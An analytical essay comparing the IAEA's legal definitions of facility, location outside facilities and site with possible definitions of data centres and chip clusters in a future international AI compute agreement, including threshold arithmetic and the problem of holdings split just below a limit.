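# Site, facility and location definitions in nuclear safeguards as templates for AI compute

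## Why safeguards define places, and what an AI agreement would have to define

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to establish whether States keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The checks depend on a few legal definitions of place: facility, location outside facilities (LOF), site and material balance area (MBA). These definitions determine, for example, which buildings a government must describe to the IAEA and which doors an inspector may ask it to open. Since about 2023, researchers have debated whether an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could borrow from safeguards, because AI depends on specialised chips, which are physical objects kept in buildings. Such an agreement would need its own definitions of place, and none exist yet.

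### The IAEA and its two agreements

The IAEA's Statute entered into force in July 1957, and the Agency carried out its first inspection in 1962. Most of its safeguards work now stems from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon States: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party undertakes to accept safeguards on all source material and special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The basic duty therefore applies to material, and places matter because inspectors have to look for the material somewhere. The treaty uses the term "principal nuclear facility" but does not define it.

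The definitions are one level down, in the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each of these States concludes with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, and the first ones date from the same year. Under its agreement, the State reports its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and admits inspectors, who compare the accounts with what they find. The wording of the agreement governs in a dispute. The IAEA also publishes a glossary, but states in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status.

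Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a UN Security Council resolution found that it had also run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Part of the programme was at the Tuwaitha research centre, where the IAEA had for years inspected declared material in nearby buildings. Routine inspections covered only the declared material and the agreed points for checking it, not the neighbouring buildings. In 1993 North Korea refused an IAEA request to visit two places it had not declared. The Agency began a review that year, called Programme 93+2, and by 1995 it had sorted the remedies into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal authority. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a text covering the second group. Each State decides separately whether to add an Additional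 Protocol to its safeguards agreement. If it does, it must declare more and give inspectors access to more places.

### Declaration, account and access

A definition of place can serve three purposes in these agreements, and much of the difficulty in borrowing from them comes from treating the three purposes as one.

The definition of a place can trigger a declaration. Once a building counts as a facility, the State must give the IAEA information about the facility's design and the nuclear material in it. The State must also describe every building in an area that counts as a site under the Additional Protocol, including buildings that have never held nuclear material.

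Defining a place can also set the unit for which accounts are kept. Bookkeeping needs a boundary so that someone can record what crosses it and count what is inside. In nuclear safeguards, that boundary is the material balance area. Inspectors can say that the books for one area, over one period, do not match the stock, but not that plutonium is missing from a country in general.

Defining a place can also limit where inspectors may go. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, routine inspectors go to agreed points where nuclear material is present or passing through. The Additional Protocol adds a right called complementary access, which extends to any place on a site.

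These jobs favour places of different sizes. Accounts are easiest to keep for a small area with few entrances, but someone looking for hidden work wants a large area that includes the workshops and waste buildings. Safeguards law handles this conflict by applying several definitions to the same area.

A national research centre might have a research reactor, a building that treats the reactor's waste, and some offices, all behind a single fence. The reactor building is a facility, because reactors are on the list of plants that always count as one. It is also a material balance area, because fresh fuel comes in, spent fuel goes out, and the operator can count the fuel elements in between. And it is part of a site, whose boundary the State has drawn around the reactor and the installations that serve it. Each of these three legal descriptions has its own consequences. The waste building, if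 it holds no nuclear material, belongs to no material balance area and need not be part of the facility. But it is on the site, because it provides the reactor with an essential service. The State must therefore describe it, and an inspector with complementary access may ask to go in. No such rule covered neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha before 1991.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one computation. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies the chips with power and cooling. A data centre can hold several clusters, and a cluster can extend over several buildings.

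A training run is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Using the finished model is called inference, and it runs on the same kinds of chip. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here means a total number of operations, not operations per second.

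*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have banned training either model. It would also restrict where chips are kept, by banning any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

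An H100 at half its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. A cluster of sixteen, which the draft allows to go unmonitored, would need two years for that, but it would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week. The unmonitored cluster could therefore do runs that the same draft wants monitored. This is not fatal to the proposal, since Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and a party could still be bound to report such runs. But a limit on the chips in a place cannot replace a limit on what they compute, because the total also depends on how long they run.

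The word "concentration" is harder to define. Sixteen chips in one room are clearly a concentration of sixteen. A company with sixteen chips in each of a hundred offices, linked by fast cable, has either a hundred permitted concentrations or one forbidden cluster, depending on a definition of place that an agreement would have to include. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) deliberately assumes the difficult case, in which developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, verification has to reach small data centres as well as large ones.

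The right threshold would also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same assurance. This is one reason they also want to restrict research. Nuclear drafters did not face this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall that quickly.

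### Who would borrow from safeguards

Scher and colleagues borrow most openly, modelling their preamble on the NPT's and citing the way the treaty left the details of inspection to agreements between each State and the IAEA. Harack and colleagues use civil nuclear energy mainly for comparison. They find that AI agreements resembling older ones on sensitive technologies are about as verifiable as those were, but that rules on computation itself pose a new problem that will take a few years of serious work to solve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. Baker had already drawn lessons from nuclear arms control in a 2023 paper. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the IAEA's own practice most closely, going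 through 24 of the Agency's tools and looking for an AI counterpart to each.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, by contrast, call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI governance in the title of their AI Frontiers article. Ian Stewart argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023 that the IAEA model may not be the best for regulating AI. Chatham House published a comment the same month arguing that the nuclear model will not work for AI. Krawec observes that such rejections tend to address whole organisations and cite differences in the technology, in enforceability or in the role of States.

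In her study, Krawec takes no side on an "IAEA for AI". She maps the tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses for State evaluation, its roughly yearly judgement on whether a State has kept to its obligations. These tools draw on three streams of information: what the State reports, what the Agency gathers in inspections and other field work, and everything else, from news articles to facts that one State volunteers about another. Analysts compare the streams, and Krawec attributes much of the system's value to this cross-checking. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in model development and another in compute, the field's word for computing power and the chips that supply it. She then judges feasibility by technical complexity, the need for multilateral cooperation, the willingness of those who would have to act, and time.

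She works through three tools in detail, chosen to show different levels of promise:

- **Open-source database (high feasibility).** The IAEA's system collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts by keyword, twice a day. Software tags each item, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's consent.
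- **Voluntary reporting (medium).** States can send the IAEA more than they owe it, such as trade data or exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can do so monthly or quarterly where an Additional Protocol requires only a yearly report. AI companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or the results of adversarial testing. All of this depends on their goodwill.
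- **Physical inventory listing (low).** A nuclear operator itemises all the material in a facility or material balance area by type, quantity, form and exact location. The AI counterpart would be a confidential hardware inventory report for each data centre, covering chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment.

The more a tool depends on a defined place, the lower its rating. The IAEA's database tags items by facility, among other things, but the tags Krawec suggests for an AI version (country, company, model and hardware) don't include facility. Voluntary reports can be about anything a company chooses. Only the inventory needs a boundary before anyone can start counting. Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, and Krawec, who considers the inventory a sound idea, rates it low for a different reason, which is that no central body has the power to demand the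 reports. A body with that power would still have to tell companies where one data centre ends and the next begins. It would also need to reconsider the phrase "in use", which Krawec applies to the hardware on the list. A nuclear inventory includes material in storage, whereas a list of hardware in use would leave out a warehouse full of new chips.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

No international agreement in force as of late November 2026 defines an AI site or any other place that inspectors could visit to check on AI. The duties in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which has been open for signature since September 2024, apply to activities in the life of an AI system. The agreements that made news in the autumn of 2026 have even less substance.

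Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, citing the Chinese account, that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other when Xi visited Washington in September. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That threshold would describe an event, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, so it would require no list of places and no visits.

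There had been a little progress by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* described the details of the incident channel as still to be settled. Bessent announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because that commitment concerns conduct, an inspector could not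 check it even with a map of every data centre in both countries.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page, voluntary domestic text that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The duties fall on companies and concern their models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. An executive order issued the same day asked for a definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days.

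Location matters more in American export policy, which needs no Chinese consent. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the move covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. To enforce such a rule, officials have to know which buildings hold the chips and who is using them from abroad.

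## Facilities and locations outside facilities: places defined by function and quantity

The IAEA's first safeguards document, from 1961, covered reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts and some small research facilities. The Board of Governors extended coverage in separate decisions, adding larger reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants (which separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel) in 1966, and conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The resulting document, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66, still left the rules for further types of plant to be developed "as necessary".

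The drafters of INFCIRC/153 kept a list and added a test of quantity. Under paragraph 106, a place is a facility if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is a reactor or a critical facility (a research assembly that can sustain a chain reaction), a plant for conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or isotope separation, or a separate storage installation.
- It is any other location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material.

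INFCIRC/153 had no name for places outside its definition of a facility. The Additional Protocol introduced the term "location outside facilities" in 1997. Article 18.j defines it as any installation or location that is not a facility and customarily uses one effective kilogram or less of nuclear material.

The list of facility types includes plants because of what they can do. A reprocessing plant is a facility no matter how little nuclear material it holds, and the State has to describe it before any material arrives. The quantity test covers places that nobody thought to list, such as a university laboratory with an unusual research programme. It also means that users of small quantities don't have to complete the paperwork required for a power station.

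Neither text defines "customarily". In its ordinary sense the word refers to a place's usual practice, so a laboratory would not become a facility by borrowing extra uranium for a single experiment, or stop being one by running down its stock before an inspection. "Used" also limits the definition, since a warehouse does not use what it stores. This is presumably why the list includes separate storage installations, which count as facilities whatever quantity they hold.

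### The effective kilogram

A kilogram of plutonium and a kilogram of natural uranium are very different things to a bomb-maker, so a threshold in plain kilograms would be either far too strict for uranium or far too loose for plutonium. The effective kilogram weights each material. Enrichment here is the share of the isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-233 in the uranium, written as a fraction. Under paragraph 104, as the IAEA sets it out, the count is:

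- for plutonium, its weight in kilograms;
- for uranium enriched to 1% or more, its weight times the square of its enrichment;
- for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, its weight times 0.0001;
- for uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, its weight times 0.00005.

Because the formula squares the enrichment, uranium at 10% counts four times as much as the same weight at 5%. The formula has no jump at 1%, where the squared enrichment is exactly 0.0001.

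The IAEA also measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Comparing this unit with the one used in the quantity test shows how much material a place can hold before that test makes it a facility.

| Material | Amount equal to one effective kilogram | Share of a significant quantity |
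|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 13% |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.2 kg | 4% |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg | 20% |
| Uranium enriched to 4.5% | 494 kg | 30% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or below), thorium | 20 tonnes | 100% |

A hospital that shields a radiation source with depleted uranium would count as a facility only if it had more than 20 tonnes of the uranium. For material that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, the threshold is a small fraction of the amount needed to make one.

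### Splitting a stock

Suppose a company that runs none of the listed plants works with 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, a common level for power-reactor fuel. If it uses all the uranium in one laboratory, the amount there is 1,000 × 0.045² = 2.03 effective kilograms, so the laboratory is a facility. If it divides the uranium equally between three separate locations, each has 0.68 effective kilograms and is a LOF. Neither agreement defines "location", so it is unclear how separate the three have to be.

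The split does not lower the ceiling on routine inspections. Paragraph 79 allows at most one a year for facilities and for accounting areas outside facilities, as long as the content or annual throughput is no more than five effective kilograms. Three LOFs with separate accounts could even receive one visit each, although the IAEA can group a State's LOFs in a single accounting area.

A State can describe a location outside facilities (LOF) in less detail than a facility, and the description is subject to less checking. For a facility, the State must supply the layout, the capacity, the flow of material and the important equipment, and inspectors may visit to verify this information under paragraph 48. For a LOF, the State need only supply a general description of the use, an address and an outline of the accounting procedures, and the paragraph 48 visits do not apply.

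Splitting does reduce inspections at the higher threshold of five effective kilograms. A plant that processes 3,000 kg of the same uranium has 6.1 effective kilograms and can receive up to about 102 person-days of inspection a year (100 plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram). Two plants with 1,500 kg each are still facilities, but each may receive only one routine inspection a year. An operator whose stock is slightly over five effective kilograms therefore has a much better reason to split it than one whose stock is slightly over one.

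In all these cases, the uranium must still be reported. The State's first report to the IAEA must list all nuclear material subject to safeguards, wherever it is, and the State must report later changes within 30 days of the end of the month. The form for a LOF is shorter, but its stock must also be declared. This makes the loophole in paragraph 106 tolerable, because an IAEA analyst can add the three entries together.

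Paragraph 106 has no rule for adding up material held at separate places, though the drafters did guard against splitting elsewhere. A State must give notice before it exports more than one effective kilogram, and several smaller shipments to the same country within three months count as one if their total exceeds that amount. The same applies to imports. The Additional Protocol goes further for uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel. The State must list every location with more than ten tonnes, and if its smaller holdings of over one tonne each add up to more than ten tonnes, it must report their total.

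### Exemptions and small quantities protocols

A State can also ask the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards altogether. Paragraph 36 allows this for certain uses, such as gram quantities in instrument sensors. Paragraph 37 allows it by amount, up to one kilogram of special fissionable material, ten tonnes of natural uranium, and twenty tonnes each of thorium and the most highly depleted uranium.

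These ceilings are totals for the whole State, so ten laboratories cannot each claim a kilogram. The weighting is also stricter than in the effective kilogram, because uranium enriched to less than 20% counts at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The 1,000 kg in the example would count as 10.1 kg against a ceiling of one, and a third of it would count as 3.4 kg. The company can split its facility into three LOFs, but none of them would qualify for exemption. At 4.5% enrichment, about 99 kg would use up the allowance for the whole State.

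An exemption must end before anyone processes the exempted material or stores it together with safeguarded material. A State with an Additional Protocol must also report the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted on the basis of quantity.

Many countries have so little nuclear material that the full safeguards procedures would be pointless. For them the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol in 1974, which suspends most of the detailed procedures in the safeguards agreement. A State qualified if its material stayed below the limits in paragraph 37 and none of it was in a facility. It then did not have to send the IAEA an initial report or early design information, or admit inspectors. The IAEA therefore had to accept a State's claim of small holdings without being able to check it. According to the IAEA's glossary, the Board recognised this as a weakness in the safeguards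 system in 2005 and revised the text. States with the revised version must send an initial report and allow inspections. They lose eligibility as soon as they decide to build a facility, whereas under the old version they could finish building it and stay eligible until nuclear material went in.

The 2005 revision is a better model for AI than the 1974 text, which excused countries with little uranium. Drafters of AI rules will be tempted to excuse countries with few chips in the same way. But a short report and a right to visit place little burden on a small country, and without them nobody can tell a country with few chips from one that has hidden its chips.

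### Design information and hidden rooms

A State describes a facility on a questionnaire that the IAEA supplies for each type of plant. The answers cover the layout, the equipment, the features that help or hinder surveillance, and the procedures for counting material. The IAEA uses them to decide where to measure, where to put seals and cameras, and what records it needs. It also uses them to draw up an essential equipment list of the systems without which the plant could not run or would run differently. Inspectors then compare the description with the building, and the State must report any relevant modification in advance.

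Under paragraph 8, the Agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and a State can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive drawings on its own premises without taking a copy. AI companies worry about revealing the design of their clusters and would want the same limits.

The design information questionnaire is the part of the law on facilities that transfers best to data centres. A data centre version would ask for floor plans, electrical and cooling capacity, the number and position of racks, and the network links into and out of the building. Inspectors could then walk through the building with the plans and look for halls that are not on them. They could also check whether the declared chips account for the installed power and cooling.

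Suppose each H100 requires 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling. A building with a 100 MW supply could then run about 71,000 of them. If the operator declares 50,000, inspectors would know to ask about the remaining 30 MW, which could power another 21,000 chips. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as spare capacity for next year.

The method is much weaker against small diversions. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, would draw about 22 kW, or around 0.02% of the building's supply. The daily variation in cooling load could easily hide that. Design verification can find a hidden hall, but finding a hidden rack takes a different method, such as a register of individual chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty combines power readings with supply-chain tracking, whistleblowers and challenge inspections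 to find chips, and at first it would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

### When a facility begins and ends

The IAEA divides the life of a facility into six phases: planned, under construction, in operation, shut-down, closed-down, and decommissioned for safeguards purposes. A shut-down facility has stopped operating but still contains nuclear material, while a closed-down facility has stopped permanently and its material is gone. It counts as decommissioned only once the IAEA has determined that the essential equipment is also gone or no longer works, so nobody can use the facility to handle nuclear material.

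The distinction between closed-down and decommissioned would be useful for AI. A data centre from which the owner has removed every chip still has its transformers, chillers and cable routes, and a new delivery of chips could return it to operation within weeks. It resembles a closed-down facility, so a sensible agreement would keep it on the list. Full decommissioning is harder to copy because the equipment in a reprocessing plant has few other uses, whereas an empty data centre can serve a bank or a video service. Few owners would agree to destroy the cooling system to prove that they had left the AI business. It is probably better to keep such buildings on a short list, with an occasional visit, for as long as they have the power supply for a large cluster.

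The start of a facility's life cycle has caused more trouble. INFCIRC/153 requires design information for a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it, and leaves the time limits to Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed documents that each State negotiates with the IAEA. Code 3.1 of these arrangements originally set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. By then a State could have spent years building a plant without telling the IAEA. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board approved a modified Code 3.1, under which a State must inform the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first.

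The industry has also adopted safeguards by design, in which designers consider inspectors' needs from the first plans onwards. Whitlock (2024), in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, stresses that the practice is voluntary and does not replace the State's duty to provide early design information.

Iran's case shows how much can depend on when the duty to report begins. Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in 2003, but in March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was returning to the old version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the new one. In September 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran could claim that this was early under the old version, since no uranium had arrived, but the modified version had required it to disclose the plant as soon as it decided to build.

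The IAEA held that Iran could not return to the earlier code on its own. The text supports the Agency, because paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 provides for changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State". Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Iran announced another enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and inspectors had still not visited the new site by November 2025. By then the IAEA and Iran had disagreed for 18 years about when a State must declare a facility.

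An AI treaty would have to allow for shorter construction times. xAI said that it built its first large cluster in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, so a deadline of 180 days before the chips arrived would have fallen before work began. This is an argument for requiring notice when the decision to build is made, as in the modified code. But a decision to build an AI data centre is harder to identify than a decision to build a reprocessing plant, because a developer can put up a data centre for general use and later install AI chips, or lease half of it to someone who does. A contract for a power connection above a certain size and an order for chips above the threshold would be easier to check, because both leave a paper trail. The duty to notify could start with whichever came first. The Iranian dispute is also a reason to put the deadline in the treaty itself, so that no State can claim that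 it accepted the deadline through an exchange of letters and may withdraw from it the same way.

### How AI rules have defined a cluster

The best-known legal definition of an AI cluster comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report large clusters to the US government, including their location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this applied to clusters whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Companies also had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department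 proposed a permanent rule that would have raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, but it never completed the rule.

MIRI's draft treaty uses the term "covered chip cluster" for any set of AI chips or networked cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if any one of three conditions holds: they are in the same place, the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or their owner has connected them to work on tasks together. A developer would have to avoid all three to keep its chips from counting as one cluster. Under the executive order, all the conditions had to hold at once, so a developer could escape by failing any of them, for example by training across linked buildings.

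The order's threshold was also more than 6,000 times the limit in the draft treaty. It corresponded to about 100,000 H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Much of the gap reflects different aims. The order was meant to get reports from a few very large operators, while Scher and colleagues want to prevent large training runs everywhere.

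The order's definition of a place was loose even for its own purpose. A cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about four months, which would not much deter a company that expected a valuable model, and the company would not have had to report the cluster. The government would have learned of such a run only through the separate duty to report training. The order also did not specify the number format for counting the 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 chips would have been enough to reach the threshold.

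Later rules have mostly regulated developers, models and chip exports rather than places. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. An American export rule of January 2025 came closer to regulating holdings, because it limited how many chips a foreign buyer could receive without an ordinary licence. The limit was equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year, added up across the buyer's orders, much as INFCIRC/153 adds up small shipments over three months. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

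None of these attempts includes a list of functions like the one in the first half of paragraph 106. A list would work well for plants that package AI chips and for warehouses that store them, since both are recognisable, and a test based on use would miss the warehouses. But a list could not separate training clusters from inference clusters, because both use the same chips in the same racks and the operator can switch between them by loading different software. The definition of a data centre therefore has to rest almost entirely on quantity, and it should drop the word "customarily", because even a brief concentration of chips matters. Uranium that briefly puts a laboratory over its limit can still be counted after it is returned, but a thousand H100s brought together for 12 days can complete a training run that the draft treaty forbids, and the chips look the same afterwards.

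### An effective kilogram for chips

The H100-equivalent is the obvious candidate for the unit. Like the effective kilogram, it allows a single threshold for a mixed stock. It needs a fixed number format, for the reason the executive order illustrates, and it leaves out memory, which matters a lot for some uses. Negotiators could settle both of these technical matters.

Deciding whether to weight chips by how they are networked is harder, but chips in one place should count in full even if no one has connected them. For training, a hundred chips with fast links are much more useful than a hundred in separate offices, much as enriched uranium is more useful to a bomb-maker than natural uranium. A rule for chips could copy the formula and multiply speed by some factor for bandwidth, but that factor can change quickly. The IAEA estimates that a State with all the necessary plants ready would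 need three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into the metal parts of a weapon, but only seven to ten days if it started with highly enriched uranium metal. Connecting idle chips in the same building takes new switches and cable, which is closer to the second case. A discount for poor networking would reward an operator for leaving chips unconnected.

A threshold in H100-equivalents would still become outdated quickly. With methods improving threefold a year, the draft treaty's limit of 16 would have to fall below two after two years. One chip in Nvidia's GB200 system is worth about 2.5, so every place with a modern AI chip would be over the limit and a threshold for places would no longer make sense. Chips also become cheaper, so more universities and ordinary firms reach any given level each year. Negotiators would face growing pressure to raise the limit when they needed to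 lower it to keep up with the risk.

Nuclear law offers little help with lowering a threshold. The Board of Governors may change the exemption ceilings in paragraph 37, but only to "greater amounts". If it adds a substance to the definition of nuclear material, the change binds a State under its safeguards agreement only when the State accepts it. The fastest procedure is in Article 16 of the Additional Protocol, which lets the Board amend the annexes listing activities and equipment on the advice of a group of experts. An amendment takes effect after four months. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three a year, it would drop by about 30% during that wait, which is tolerable if the experts set the threshold low enough to allow for it. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the thresholds once the agreement is in force. They want few parties involved so that decisions can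 be quick, and propose an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China. Other countries may object to the two largest owners of AI chips deciding how many chips everyone else can keep.

### Holdings just below the line

An operator with 15 H100-equivalents in each of many places is the AI counterpart of the company with three laboratories. The executive order's reporting rule for clusters did not cover those below the threshold. INFCIRC/153 is more sensible because it requires information on what is held and where, even at places below the threshold for a facility. An AI agreement could include a lower tier modelled on the LOF, requiring the owner's name, the address, the number and type of chips and a sentence on their use. It could also count the holdings of each owner and its affiliates together, as INFCIRC/153 does with small shipments. Ownership is easy to disguise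 through subsidiaries and rental contracts, so this rule would be less effective against operators determined to evade it.

A ceiling for the whole country, as in paragraph 37, is hard to set, though it looks like the stronger remedy. The nuclear ceilings work because none of them exceeds one significant quantity. A State that exempts all the plutonium it can has one kilogram outside safeguards, and a weapon takes about eight. Suppose the equivalent rule for AI is that a country's exempt chips, taken together, should need at least a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the draft treaty would ban a run. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, the ceiling would be 32 H100s for the entire country.

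No government with a serious university system could accept that figure. A ceiling of 16,000 chips would be more realistic, but that many could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours if someone connected them without loss. Chips scattered across a thousand offices would be much slower, and gathering them would be conspicuous. Still, chip exemptions would lack the margin that makes nuclear exemptions safe, so an agreement would do better to exempt small holders from inspection and design questionnaires but keep their chips on the national declaration.

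## The Additional Protocol's definition of a site

Legally, a facility is the plant itself. Much of what a secret weapons programme would need, such as workshops, waste tanks and trained staff, is likely to be nearby. The Additional Protocol covers the neighbouring buildings through its concept of a site, defined in Article 18.b.

### What went wrong at Tuwaitha

The material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre south-east of Baghdad, included highly enriched fuel for research reactors. In other buildings at the centre, Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium with large electromagnets and separating gram quantities of plutonium from irradiated fuel. They also irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor that the inspectors visited.

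*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes the failure in Iraq mainly to the safeguards agreement, and less to how the IAEA applied it. Paragraph 76 of INFCIRC/153 confined routine inspectors to the accounting records and the agreed checking points. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection if it found a State's information inadequate. But it knew too little about the rest of Tuwaitha to doubt what Iraq had told it, so it needed a right of access that did not depend on suspicion.

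There was also a practical reason to concentrate on the neighbouring buildings. A secret laboratory in the desert needs its own power line, guards and radiation specialists, and a satellite may photograph its construction. A nuclear research centre already has all of these, and their presence surprises nobody. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) state that the main purpose of the rules on sites is to make sure that nobody is using the staff, equipment and services of a declared plant for undeclared work.

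### Article 18.b, clause by clause

**The State delimits the area** in documents it already owes the IAEA, either the design information for a facility or the shorter description of a LOF. The boundary has often existed for years when a State adopts the Protocol. A place with no facility and no LOF has no site. If a factory on an ordinary industrial estate makes centrifuge parts, the State must declare it under a different article, but the buildings around it don't become a site.

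Every working LOF has a site, though the site can be tiny. For a hospital that uses depleted uranium as shielding, the IAEA accepts a site of one or a few rooms. It prefers that the State request an exemption for the uranium, because a place that holds only exempted material is no longer a LOF.

A closed-down facility keeps its site until the State declares it decommissioned and the IAEA agrees. A closed-down location outside facilities (LOF) keeps its site only if it had hot cells (shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control) or was used for work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. For example, an ordinary laboratory that measured uranium samples no longer has a site after the last sample is removed.

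The site "shall also include" all installations co-located with the facility or LOF "for the provision or use of essential services". Article 18.b names three kinds: hot cells for irradiated materials that contain no nuclear material, installations that treat, store or dispose of waste, and buildings associated with the specialised nuclear equipment and materials that the State declares under Annex I. The list is open-ended, and the IAEA guidelines add training centres, electrical substations, cooling towers, mechanical workshops and general stores.

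On a natural reading, the words "or use" mean that the clause covers installations that use services from the reactor's owner as well as those that provide services to the reactor. A waste plant provides a service, but a hidden laboratory would more likely use the owner's services without providing any, although the guidelines mostly discuss installations that provide them.

No one has defined "co-located" by distance. The IAEA advises States to declare installations that are near the facility and essential to its nuclear work. States need to include ordinary utilities, such as a sewage plant, only if they are co-located. An installation just outside what people would normally consider the site, such as a training centre or a computing service, is part of the site if the nuclear work depends on it. Ownership should make no difference, and a site may consist of two or more separate areas of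 land.

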